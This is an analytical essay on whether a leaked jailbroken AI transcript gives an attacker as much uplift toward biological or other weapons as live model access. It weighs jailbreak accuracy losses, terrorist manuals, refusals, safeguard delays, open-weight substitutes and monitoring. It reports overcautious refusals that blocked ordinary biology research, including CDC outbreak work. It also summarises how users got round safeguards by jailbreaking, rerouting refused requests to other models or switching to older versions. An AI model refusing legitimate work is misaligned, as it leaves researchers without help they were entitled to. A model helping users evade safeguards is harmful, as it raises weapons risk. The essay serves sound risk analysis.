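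Jailbreaking caused a larger loss on reasoning than on recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 12.0% on the questions that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on those that needed the most. The strongest models lost almost nothing when they only had to recall facts. In a preliminary test where a version of Opus 4.6 had to carry out a longer task for the user, the average loss was 40%. Jailbreaking a strong model may therefore barely affect the facts in a protocol, but it could do more damage where the model has to adapt a method or combine many decisions.

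Zhu and colleagues chose the most effective of ten ways of phrasing the questions for each jailbreak, so the losses are closer to a skilled user's than a casual user's. The questions were also multiple choice with four options, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Guessing would rarely produce a correct figure in a written protocol, so losses there might be larger.

However, some jailbreaks caused much smaller losses than the average, and one reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only about 2%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks would not get past the filters Anthropic now uses, so the average doesn't describe the attacks that would succeed today. A strong model can also lose a large percentage of its accuracy and still do better than a weaker one. With its reasoning at the maximum, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five sets of questions.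 Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making answers worse, which is sound advice for the strongest models. But in an old transcript from a small model, the jailbreak may well have made the answers substantially worse.

### Ten facts that must all be right

A small loss of accuracy can matter when many facts must all be right. Suppose a text contains ten essential facts and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten are right 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An extraction loss of 7.7% lowers the accuracy for each fact to about 74% and the chance that all ten are right to 5%. A loss of 33.1% lowers these figures to about 54% and 0.2%.

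| | Accuracy per fact | Average number wrong | All ten right | At least eight right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 80% | 2.0 | 11% | 68% |
| Loss of 7.7% | 74% | 2.6 | 5% | 49% |
| Loss of 33.1% | 54% | 4.6 | 0.2% | 8% |

Even the smaller loss of accuracy on each fact more than halves the chance that the whole text is right, because errors compound across facts as they do across a long series of steps. Better models raise that chance just as quickly. At 95% accuracy for each fact, the text is free of error 60% of the time.

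The last column matters because a protocol can still work despite some mistakes. Jia and colleagues say that many laboratory protocols tolerate a fair amount of user error. If a protocol works as long as eight of the ten facts are right, a text from a strong jailbroken model has about an even chance of being good enough, whereas a text from a small one will usually fail. But Jia and colleagues mean mistakes in carrying out a protocol, such as being slightly careless with the right material. An error in the text could be more serious, because using the wrong material throughout could make success impossible.

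As in the clock example, errors may cluster, because one underlying mistake may lead to several others. Error-free texts would then be more common than in the table, although the average number of errors would stay the same.

If two of ten statements are false, a specialist might correct them immediately. A beginner who knew that exactly two were wrong would still have 45 possible pairs to check, and would not know the correct facts even after finding the right pair.

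### Old errors and newer models

A saved transcript keeps its errors, but a newer model might find them. Researchers are already working on this for ordinary laboratory protocols, because scientists often have to use imperfect ones. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes software, built around an existing language model, that corrects protocols before people or machines carry them out. Its developers introduced four kinds of error into protocols and asked the software and several leading models to repair them. The software did better than the models alone, especially when finding the error required comparing different parts of the protocol. Learning from 100 examples of each kind of error raised its repair score by another 7.1 points out of 100. Other language models gave these scores, although experts checked a sample of the answers.

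Rodriguez and colleagues showed that newer models avoid several of the old mistakes, but a model that avoids a mistake in its own writing may not reliably object to it in someone else's finished document. Mythos 5 carried out flawed requests, which gives some reason to doubt that it would. Models can also introduce new errors, such as the unsupported additions in the sequencing protocols.

In the example with ten facts, the text with an extraction loss of 7.7% is free of error 5% of the time. If a newer model corrects half of the false statements and changes nothing else, the chance of an error-free text rises to 25%. If it also makes one in ten of the true statements false, the chance rises only to 10%. A reader who can't judge the original text will also have trouble judging the corrections.

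An old transcript may therefore become more useful over time, because its readers have better tools for correcting it. But those tools may also make the transcript unnecessary. A model that can find every error in a protocol can probably write a good protocol itself, so the transcript would matter mainly if the newer model would check a protocol but refused to write one.

### Why inaccurate texts may spread

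The most widely circulated texts are not necessarily the most accurate. People can be alarmed or impressed by a transcript without knowing whether its instructions would work. Nikolić and colleagues observe that even human graders need expertise to judge harmful answers. Most people who share a screenshot don't have that expertise.

Showing that a model answered is also much easier than showing that its answer was good. Zhu and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that many jailbreaks produced answers that seemed to comply but were worse than the model's normal work. One study argued that many of the answers were made up and posed no real threat. Such an answer still proves that the safeguard failed, which may be all the person sharing it wants to show.

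A weapon protocol can become popular without anybody finding out that it is wrong, because hardly anyone will try it and anyone who does has good reason not to post the result. Errors in a bread recipe are easier to discover because many people bake it and report what happened.

A text is probably more shocking when it is long, confident and apparently precise, but a model can write that way without being accurate. An answer that admitted it was unsure of three important figures might be more useful to a careful reader, but it would make a less frightening screenshot. There is therefore reason to expect a weak link between shock and accuracy, but how weak is unknown, since no study seems to have compared the hazardous texts that spread with those that don't.

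A shocking text can still be useful. The scientist who received the 8,000-word protocol thought it was dangerous even though parts of it were inaccurate. Accuracy may also matter more when people share texts in private. A few trained people exchanging transcripts would be able and motivated to discard bad ones and correct the rest, so the texts they keep could be much better than those that attract public attention.

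## When a fixed document is enough

A few trained people who have corrected a transcript together may have little left to ask a model. For them, *t* would be close to *a*, and a later refusal would do little to stop them. A saved text could also give most of the available help if the task is short, the reader lacks only one fact, or the valuable part is a strategic idea rather than a procedure.

A text can be sufficient without adding to the danger if its reader could have found equally good instructions in a library. Leaks matter most when *t* is close to *a* and well above *b*.

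### Short tasks

Live assistance has fewer chances to help with a short job. In the clock example with equal steps, each step went right 90% of the time, and good live assistance raised that to 97%. For a job with *n* steps, the chance of success with the text alone, as a share of the chance with both, is

*t* / *a* = (0.90 / 0.97)ⁿ

This comes to 80% for three steps, about 50% for nine and 22% for twenty. A short text also contains fewer facts that could be wrong. If a model gets each fact right 80% of the time, it will get three essential facts all right 51% of the time, and ten all right 11% of the time.

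Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation concluded in *The Terrorism Acts in 2021* that people had built enough home-made explosive devices from internet recipes to show that some online material makes attacks easier. Such attacks used to depend on expert bomb-makers or on manuals passed in secret. The reviewer added that manuals are not "self-executing", because someone must still decide to use them for terrorism.

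These cases show that a recipe can be enough, but not how often, since people who tried one and failed may never be noticed. The recipes were also already online, so a chatbot's version might have added little. Producing a pathogen and turning it into a weapon takes far longer than following a recipe, so this condition would rarely help a biological attacker.

### What manuals gave Islamist terrorists

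A document is less likely to be enough for longer, more practical work. Michael Kenney, who studies how militants learn, argued in *Beyond the Internet* (2010) that online manuals were of limited use to Islamist terrorists. In his account, the internet was good at spreading *techne*, the abstract technical knowledge that a manual can set out in logical steps, but bad at spreading *mētis*, the practical knowledge that people gain by doing something themselves.

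Kenney described his evidence in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), an article for the National Institute of Justice. He spent five months in Britain and Spain, where he interviewed many militants and dozens of police and intelligence officials, and he also drew on court documents and news reports. Kenney says the medical doctors behind the failed car bombs in London and Glasgow in 2007 lacked the bomb-making skills of the petty criminals who had attacked London's transport system two years earlier.

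The doctors could presumably read a manual at least as well as the earlier bombers, so general education was evidently not what mattered. But two of the 2005 bombers had trained in Pakistan, and two plots are too few to separate the effect of that training from other differences between the groups.

Much of what Kenney counts as practical knowledge has little to do with building a weapon. Two of the September 11 hijackers were experienced fighters whom al-Qaeda had originally chosen as pilots. They struggled to rent an apartment in California, let alone learn English and finish pilot training, and men who had lived in Germany for years replaced them. A general manual is little help with such problems, but a live model can answer questions about a particular city or a foreign language. Live assistance could therefore supply some of the practical knowledge that Kenney found missing from manuals.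 It couldn't replace repeated practice, which, as he points out, also exposes plotters to the police.

Kenney's conclusion has other limits. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), an earlier account of the research, found that terrorists learned mostly through hands-on training from other terrorists, but it drew on case studies from only two countries. Kenney also suggested that Islamist groups made little use of the internet for training because it didn't work well. They may have needed it less, since some of their members could attend camps. In *The Internet*, Stenersen (2008) found no organised effort by al-Qaeda to train its followers online. She described the internet as a "resource bank" that sympathisers largely maintained. Like the readers of a leaked transcript, those sympathisers had documents but no organised teacher, and nobody had tested how they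 would do with a teacher.

Later research suggests that reliance on the internet varies between groups and over time. *Same Kind of Different* (Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson, 2017) discusses a finding that extreme right-wing offenders were significantly more likely to learn online than jihadist-inspired ones. *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States*, a study of 231 people, found heavy use of the internet to learn about planned activities, but online contact did not seem to replace meeting in person.

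### One attacker and 600 manuals

The most important case against Kenney's view is Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011 by bombing Oslo's government district and then shooting people at a political youth camp on the island of Utøya. Brent and McKelvey use the bomb as evidence that a person can complete difficult technical work without formal training or a teacher. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* reports that they judge the work he described to be more complex than the laboratory manipulations used to study animal viruses. That comparison is disputable because the two kinds of work require different skills.

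In a review of a book on Breivik's attacks, Feldman (2015) notes that Breivik had no previous knowledge of explosives. Pantucci (2011) concluded in *What Have We Learned about Lone Wolves from Anders Behring Breivik?* that he had acted alone and relied heavily on the internet for operational information. Breivik claimed to have studied more than 600 bomb-making manuals, according to *Performing Justice, Coping with Trauma*, by Bjørgo, de Graaf and colleagues.

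Breivik is an unreliable witness on some subjects, but probably not on how he prepared. Hemmingby and Bjørgo studied about 1,200 pages of summaries from 220 hours of his police interviews for *The Dynamics of a Terrorist Targeting Process* (2016). Breivik had invented an organisation and accomplices, and he sometimes seemed to make up clever reasons for his decisions afterwards. But the police found little discrepancy between his account of his preparations and the evidence.

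Breivik's case is still far from showing that one document is enough. A reader with hundreds of manuals can compare them and notice where they disagree, which the reader of a single transcript can't do. Brent and McKelvey's own account also includes choices that depended on his circumstances and repeated troubleshooting that went beyond the written instructions. He gained practical skill by doing the work, as Kenney says people do. The two accounts conflict mainly over whether he needed a teacher.

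Working without a teacher slowed him down. Bjørgo and colleagues report that he planned three car bombs but gave up that plan because building one took much longer than he expected. He told the court that he couldn't produce enough explosives and that he worried about killing too many people he considered innocent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Norwegian murderer Breivik had planned even more sweeping attack* (2012). GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that he also wanted to bomb a journalism conference but ran out of time to make the bomb. He meant the one bomb he did build to bring down the building, but it failed to. It killed eight of his 77 victims, so the total death toll is a poor measure of how much the manuals taught him.

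A knowledgeable assistant might have saved even someone this persistent some of that time, so *a* − *t* was probably above zero. But his case provides no evidence of a large *t* − *b*, because he worked entirely from baseline sources, and a leaked transcript would have added one more manual to the roughly 600 he already had. Hemmingby and Bjørgo also stress that he wasn't a typical solo terrorist, and we can't tell from one success how many other people read the same manuals and failed.

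### A nuclear weapon designed from public sources

Skilled readers can do much more with documents, at least in theory. The secret American experiment with three young physicists, mentioned earlier, was the Nth Country Experiment. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory began it in the spring of 1964 to see whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of it, two recent PhDs started the work and a third later replaced one of them. They could use published literature and get help with computing, but had to avoid all classified information.

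The laboratory also had to keep its own weapons experts from helping by accident. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because managers worried about leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". A designer who sees an expert look surprised at an idea learns something about it. By preventing this, the laboratory came close to separating the effect of documents from the effect of live contact with an expert.

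The physicists finished a draft of their final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, told them that their device would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, describes the report as an official study showing that essentially no secrets remained in nuclear weapon design. The Nuclear Museum is more cautious, because the government has withheld so much of the report that outsiders can't check whether the design was credible. The evidence that the physicists succeeded consists of brief official descriptions and the participants' memories.

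Who the readers were mattered to the result. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory chose its staff strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They may also have taken longer than necessary, since they passed over a simpler design partly because the harder one was a more appealing problem. Two reviewers pointed out that a real government might have preferred quick results.

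Most of the work of building a weapon remains after the design is finished. Nobody built this one, and the report assumed that the imaginary country would have factories to make the parts. It estimated that facilities to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million in 1960s money, plus around $10 million a year to run, including pay for several hundred people. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a weapon, but that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on the understanding behind them. The slow progress of the Soviet and British bomb projects supports his view.

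A leaked design could have saved the three physicists up to three person-years of work, which counts as uplift in speed. But they eventually succeeded without one, so it would have added little to their chance of producing a design. It also would not have given their imaginary country a weapon.

### One fact or one idea

The physicists had the advantage of knowing that a nuclear bomb could be built, whereas the scientists at wartime Los Alamos had not been sure. A fact like this fits in a sentence and is as useful in a saved text as in a conversation, because using it requires no troubleshooting.

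Most missing facts are less decisive. In the DNA assembly task of the Active Site trial, many people chose the wrong pieces, and a short note listing the right ones could have helped them. But most people who had a workable plan still failed, so knowing the right pieces was often not enough.

A reader also has to notice the fact, which is easy to miss in a drawing like the one of the sapphire's short thread. If someone lacks three essential facts, a text that supplies only one may not change the result. A single fact is enough mainly for a reader who can already do everything else and knows what is missing.

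An idea about strategy can keep even more of its usefulness than a technical fact when it is copied, because it doesn't depend on the reader's equipment. Jens Kuhn made the best case for this when he told The New York Times that logistical ideas from chatbots could help skilled biologists refine an attack. If he is right, a biologist with laboratory skills might gain more from a page of ideas than from a long protocol.

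Kuhn gave an expert's judgment of a text, but nobody has tested whether skilled people plan better after reading one. Someone with an idea for using a weapon still has to carry it out. Live access still has some advantages here, because a user can reject a bad idea and ask for others that suit their resources. Police and public health agencies can also prepare for a published idea, but they may never learn about one that came up in a private conversation.

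### How expertise cuts both ways

An expert can correct a faulty text without live assistance, but often could have managed without the text too, so the text may add little.

In an invented example, an expert has a 60% chance of success at the baseline, 68% with a saved text, and 70% with a live model as well. The text adds eight of the ten points, so a later refusal by the model can remove only two. A trained technician goes from 5% to 20% with the text, and to 45% with the model as well. The text adds only 15 of those 40 points, but that is still nearly twice as many as it adds for the expert. The text therefore comes closer to being enough for the expert, even though the expert needs it less.

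A small increase in an expert's chance of success might matter more than a larger increase in a novice's, because experts, though rarer, could attempt much more damaging attacks. Brent and McKelvey argue that existing tests of AI models overlook the help the models can give to people who are already skilled.

Expertise is also narrow. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise suggested that even a trained microbiologist may need a model to supply specialist knowledge. Someone with strong general skills but little knowledge of the particular problem could be the most dangerous reader of a good transcript, because they would learn something from it and have the skills to use it. Kuhn's skilled biologists fit this description when they turn from growing a virus to planning an attack.

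Such readers may still want live assistance. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to extract a toxin. An investigator told The New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI responded that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already accessible online. The accusation doesn't establish whether the answers helped him.

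### Reader skill and task length

The table combines these cases with the earlier ones. "Evidence" means people did comparable work and someone recorded the results. "Argument" means the entry rests on reasoning or expert opinion. No entry comes from a direct comparison between a saved AI transcript and a live model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises biological and chemical risks in practice, partly because uplift studies are difficult to run.

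| Reader | One fact or idea | Short task | Long project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | The text matters more, if the reader recognises what is useful and can act on it. **Argument** | The text can be enough. **Evidence** from devices built from internet recipes, with no count of failures | Access probably matters more, but both may add little. **Argument** for the split, since the Active Site trial measured only the combined effect. The Norwegian attacker is **evidence** that a rare novice can manage with many documents |
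| Some relevant training | The text matters more, especially if only one thing was missing. **Argument** | The text matters more for written work. **Weak evidence** from a virology design task on which models added nothing when everyone had the key paper | Access matters more, because the reader has the skill to use detailed advice. **Argument** |
| Expert | The text matters more, particularly outside the reader's own specialty. **Argument**, including Kuhn's opinion | The text matters more, but adds little to a high baseline. **Argument** | For a design on paper, documents can be enough. **Evidence** from the Nth Country Experiment. For building or production, access matters more. **Evidence** from the TEA laser and the Soviet weapons plants, where the live help came from people |

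## What later refusals still protect

On long projects, a live model probably helps most readers more than a saved text does, so a later refusal could still deny them valuable help. How much it denies them depends on where else they can get help. But refusals also turn away biologists with legitimate questions.

### The value left after a leak

As before, *b*, *t* and *a* are an attacker's chances of success at the baseline, with a saved transcript added, and with live assistance as well. Some attackers can get equally good live assistance from another model. Call their share *s*. A refusal makes no difference to them. It lowers everyone else's chance of success from *a* to *t* if the transcript has leaked, and from *a* to *b* if it hasn't. Averaged over all attackers, the refusal lowers the chance of success by

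(1 − *s*)(*a* − *t*) after a leak

(1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*) without a leak

Dividing the first expression by the second gives the share of its value that the refusal keeps after a leak:

(*a* − *t*) / (*a* − *b*)

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker's chance of success is 1% without AI help (*b*) and 4% with live help (*a*), and half of attackers could get equally good help elsewhere. A later refusal keeps 83% of its value if the leaked transcript raises the chance of success to 1.5%, but only 17% if the transcript raises it to 3.5%.

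The share *s* cancels out of the ratio because substitutes reduce the value of a refusal by the same proportion with or without a leak. Substitutes still affect how many successful attacks a refusal prevents, which the table shows per 1,000 attackers.

| Attackers with an equal substitute | No leak | Weak transcript (*t* = 1.5%) | Strong transcript (*t* = 3.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 | 5 |
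| Half | 15 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Nine in ten | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of value kept | 100% | 83% | 17% |

A refusal can therefore keep most of its value and still prevent very few successes. If nine in ten attackers have a substitute, a refusal that keeps 83% of its value prevents only 2.5 successes per 1,000.

In the calculation, every attacker has the transcript, but in practice many may never find it. How widely a transcript circulates can matter as much as its quality. If only one in five attackers has the strong transcript, the refusal keeps 83% of its value, the same as if every attacker had the weak one.

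A leak might also raise *s*, because some models may be able to find the fault in a protocol but not write a good one. Those models would be an equal substitute only for someone who already has the transcript. If leaking the weak transcript raised *s* from 50% to 70%, the refusal would prevent 7.5 successes per 1,000 instead of 12.5, and would keep 50% of its value instead of 83%.

To remove *a* − *t*, the model must also refuse to help people adapt a protocol they already have or work out why it is failing. Google's statement that its newest models would no longer answer the request for a virus protocol does not show whether they would refuse these later questions.

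### Safeguards that cost time

A determined user may eventually get past a refusal, so *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures safeguards by how much time they add to each request. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one involves an imaginary developer and an attacker who has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

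The developer pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long it takes. It adds time for the accounts they would have lost to bans. Experts then estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time spent, both without AI and with a model that has no safeguards. They also estimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying.

Let *U*(*x*) be the chance of success after *x* days with the unprotected model, and *P*(*x*) the chance after *x* days with the protected one. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes *E*(*r*) extra days, then

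*P*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *U*(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker facing safeguards can reach the same chance of success but needs longer to do it. Suppose a project requires 60 answers and the attacker can use three a day. Without safeguards, the model would provide them in 20 days. If the safeguards add a day to each request, the same progress takes 80 days, and many attackers will give up before then. Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk by multiplying the resulting chance of success by the number of attempts and the harm from each success. They then subtract the risk without any AI to get the uplift.

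The paper's second equation, which gives the risk without AI, appears to have the wrong subscript. It uses the success curve for the unprotected model, although the paper defines a separate curve for people with no AI. As printed, the equation would make the uplift negative whenever safeguards slowed anyone down.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden release of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards at once. Risk still rises gradually, because attackers have weeks or months of work left to do. In the example, risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, so a developer that responds within one month, if necessary by restricting access to the model, acts in time. The three months come from illustrative settings in what they call a toy model, and the one-month response time is arbitrary, so neither number is an estimate for a real system.

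The simulation shows how a later refusal can work even after some users have received answers, by interrupting projects that still need more. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave threats that develop within days as an open problem.

A leaked transcript worsens this difficulty because the attacker has fewer requests left to make. If it contains answers to 50 of the 60 requests in the example, the safeguards can delay only the other ten. The project then takes 30 days instead of 80.

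The paper's assumptions would make a transcript even more powerful than that. Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers make the same requests they would make to an unprotected model, in the same order. If every attacker did this, a complete record of one successful project would already contain the answers to the next attacker's requests. The safeguards would add no time, and *t* would equal *a*. The simulation allows for people sharing a jailbreak, but each attacker still has to make the requests. When people share answers, only one person has to spend time getting past the safeguards.

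Troubleshooting questions depend on what went wrong. Suppose a project has ten stages, and each can fail in five equally likely ways. If one person has one failure at each stage, their transcript will cover ten of the 50 possible failures. A second person who also has one failure at each stage will, on average, find only two of their ten in that transcript. They would still need to ask about the other eight, and safeguards could delay those requests.

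The fixed list of requests is a reasonable simplification for measuring how well safeguards protect a live model. But it can't measure how much a leaked transcript helps someone build a weapon, because it leaves out the main reason for asking follow-up questions.

### Older versions

People whose request is refused may be able to ask an earlier version of the same model. Kevin Esvelt told The New York Times that Anthropic had changed Claude's filters to make Claude refuse to discuss a particular microbial threat to agriculture. When the newspaper asked about the same microbe, Claude refused and suggested continuing with a previous version. The older version then detailed the conditions in which the microbe could destroy thousands of acres of an important crop. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said the switch was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

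Her reply is more convincing about what older models know than about what they refuse. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts written by experts, 398 that models should refuse from the general public and 144 that they should answer. Eight of Anthropic's stronger models refused more than 90% of the risky prompts, but two of its less capable ones refused only 28% and 41%. Any protection from using these weaker models therefore has to come from the poorer quality of their answers.

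Anthropic has some evidence that the answers are poorer. Its September 2026 report on misuse describes a researcher, in a country where it doesn't offer Claude, who spent weeks planning experiments on a dangerous animal virus. Anthropic says its filters confined this work to its weakest class of models, and estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help. The company is judging its own product, but the models also fell well short of experts on demanding biology tasks.

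The fallback won't always be so weak. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when filters block a biology request to Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. But in another case from the September report, a user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the hypothesis and experimental design. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A fallback that can do this work is a substantial substitute, even if the blocked model is better.

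A partial substitute reduces the value of a refusal without eliminating it. Suppose an attacker with the weak transcript has a 4% chance of success with the newest model and a 3% chance with its predecessor. The attacker's chance falls by one percentage point if only the newest model refuses, and by 2.5 points if both do. The developer of a closed model can make both versions refuse, or withdraw the old one. The researcher working on the animal virus had to change models when Anthropic retired one of them.

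### Rival developers and open-weight models

A developer has no such control over its rivals. In the *BioTIER* tests, models' refusal rates on risky prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. An attacker could therefore find a public model to answer almost any of these prompts.

This doesn't mean that *s* is close to 100%. Marshall and colleagues counted a response if it gave the substance of what was requested, even if it was incomplete or inaccurate. Many of the most permissive models were old or small. When the team retested four leading closed models in July 2026, together they answered only about 60% of the risky prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total. An attacker who wanted help from one of the strongest models would have had far fewer options. The test also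 used single requests, so it doesn't show how willing the models would be to help throughout a long project.

The same retests show that *s* can change within weeks. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the risky prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20's from 80% to 68%. One developer may add refusals while a competitor makes its model refuse less, and a later refusal may also be temporary.

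One case is good evidence that refusals make people try other models. Anthropic describes a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's operator routed the requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered, so the case doesn't show that users got equally good help.

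Open-weight models are the hardest substitute to remove because they come with "no undo button" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Their safeguards are also much easier to disable than those of closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many refuse little to begin with. Even the most cautious open-weight model in the *BioTIER* tests, gpt-oss-120b, refused only 47% of the risky prompts.

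These models can also be nearly as good as closed ones at the kind of help that matters after a leak. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology that OpenAI ran in August 2025. On that test, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models of both kinds came within five points of the estimated score for human experts. If these scores reflect how useful the models are in practice, an attacker would have lost little by switching from a closed model to an open one.

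*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by six to twelve months, while SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts the gap at around four months. If these figures hold for weapons-related biology, refusing a given kind of help delays access to it by roughly four months to a year. By then the newest closed models will have improved again, so their refusals can still withhold help that open models can't yet give.

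SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is true of help that the open models can already give. But safeguards can still block the extra help that only the newest closed models can provide, which matters unless that help would make little difference to an attacker.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest open models take resources and expertise to run and modify, so the risk from them is greatest among well-resourced attackers. A novice with a laptop may therefore have a worse substitute than an organised group. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and nobody appears to have measured *s* directly.

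A closed model's outputs can also help train another model, which may then offer some of the same abilities without the refusals.

### What developers can see

A developer can monitor live use of its model, but it can't monitor people reading a saved transcript. The September 2026 report describes five biology cases that Anthropic discovered through such monitoring. In one, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute on making a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated, found the platform that was sending refused requests to a competitor, banned the accounts involved, and shared its findings with other AI companies and the authorities.

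The case that best shows the difference between saved text and live access involved conventional weapons. A team in northern Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software for a rocket. The team test-fired one, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why. It evidently wanted a diagnosis that a saved answer can't provide, and asking for one revealed the test to Anthropic. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the team had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude.

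This case is weaker evidence about a novice making a biological weapon. The team already had relevant expertise and hardware, and Claude can write and test software itself. But the case shows a real weapons project going back to a model after a failure, which the experiments with volunteers could not show.

Monitoring can also make live assistance less useful to an attacker. Suppose it stops one in five live users before they finish. In the earlier example, this would reduce the chance of success with live assistance from 4% to 3.2%, below the 3.5% chance with the strong transcript alone. Refusing people who had that transcript would then no longer lower their chance of success. Refusing people with only the weak transcript would still help, because live assistance would still more than double their chance of success.

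Bans may not last. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access to Claude within days, and the virus research continued with some editorial help from the model. Anthropic now thinks it must check who users are and keep some data on what they do, as well as filter requests.

Developers can also find it hard to interpret what they see. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to tell whether the research in the five biology cases was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens were existing public health threats, and the scientists may have hidden their identities just to use the best tools. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

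Not every developer has to look for such cases, either. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing them but stressed that its efforts were voluntary. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that developers of open-weight models often can't look at all.

Refusals and monitoring can therefore work against each other. A refusal that drives someone to a model on their own computer may deny them some help, but it also stops the developer from seeing what they do next. If the developer instead sends them to a weaker version of the same model, it can still see what they do. This is a better argument for Anthropic's fallback than the claim that older models are less likely to provide harmful information, but it holds only if the company notices misuse and acts before the weaker model has helped too much.

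### What refusals cost biologists

More than half of the 52 models in the *BioTIER* tests answered over 98% of the prompts that experts considered safe. The two that refused these prompts most often, both made by Anthropic, answered 76% and 79%. The safe questions they refused were mainly about subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as virology and biosafety. These refusals therefore affect people who work to understand and prevent disease more than students asking about basic biology.

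Some researchers have lost access when they needed it. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during an outbreak. In June 2026, pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash from AI researchers against Fable 5, which Anthropic had promoted for drug discovery but which rerouted biology and chemistry questions to an earlier model.

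Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology requests. In August, it retrained the filter and reported that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork became much less likely to trigger the filter. But Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because the filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecule design.

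The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives *BioTIER* results for a newer model, cautions that a high refusal rate doesn't show the harm from refusing legitimate biology requests. Each refusal counts once, whether a student can easily look up the answer or the refusal delays a vaccine.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on risky prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while its performance on safe ones changed by no more than about two. Marshall and colleagues reasonably conclude that better safeguards don't have to make a model less useful. But experts had already sorted the prompts into risky and safe ones, and many follow-up questions would be much harder to sort.

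A request for a weapon protocol is comparatively easy to recognise, but refusing it does nothing about copies that people already have. After a leak, live help is still valuable for tasks such as finding out why cells died or why a reaction failed, and biologists ask such questions every day. The refusals that would protect most against someone with a transcript may therefore be the ones that interfere most with ordinary science. Anthropic makes a similar point about highly technical work with both peaceful and harmful uses, where a filter can't reliably identify what the user intends.

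A leak also makes a refusal harder to justify, because it reduces the refusal's benefit but not the burden on legitimate users. With the strong transcript in the earlier example, a refusal keeps one-sixth of its benefit, so it is justified only if its benefit without the leak would have been at least six times the burden. With the weak transcript, 1.2 times is enough. Developers who fear a catastrophe may think even the sixfold test is easy to meet, since preventing one pandemic would justify a great deal of inconvenience. That argument is weaker where substitutes are common, because the refusal may then prevent very few attacks.

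Giving vetted scientists a less restricted model could reduce how much refusals hinder their work. SecureBio recommends this in its *BioTIER* categories for research with some potential for misuse, but would keep the most dangerous information from almost everyone. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI admits that its normal safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, and offers access to selected institutions that have service agreements with it. Anthropic similarly vets organisations that want to use Mythos 5.2.

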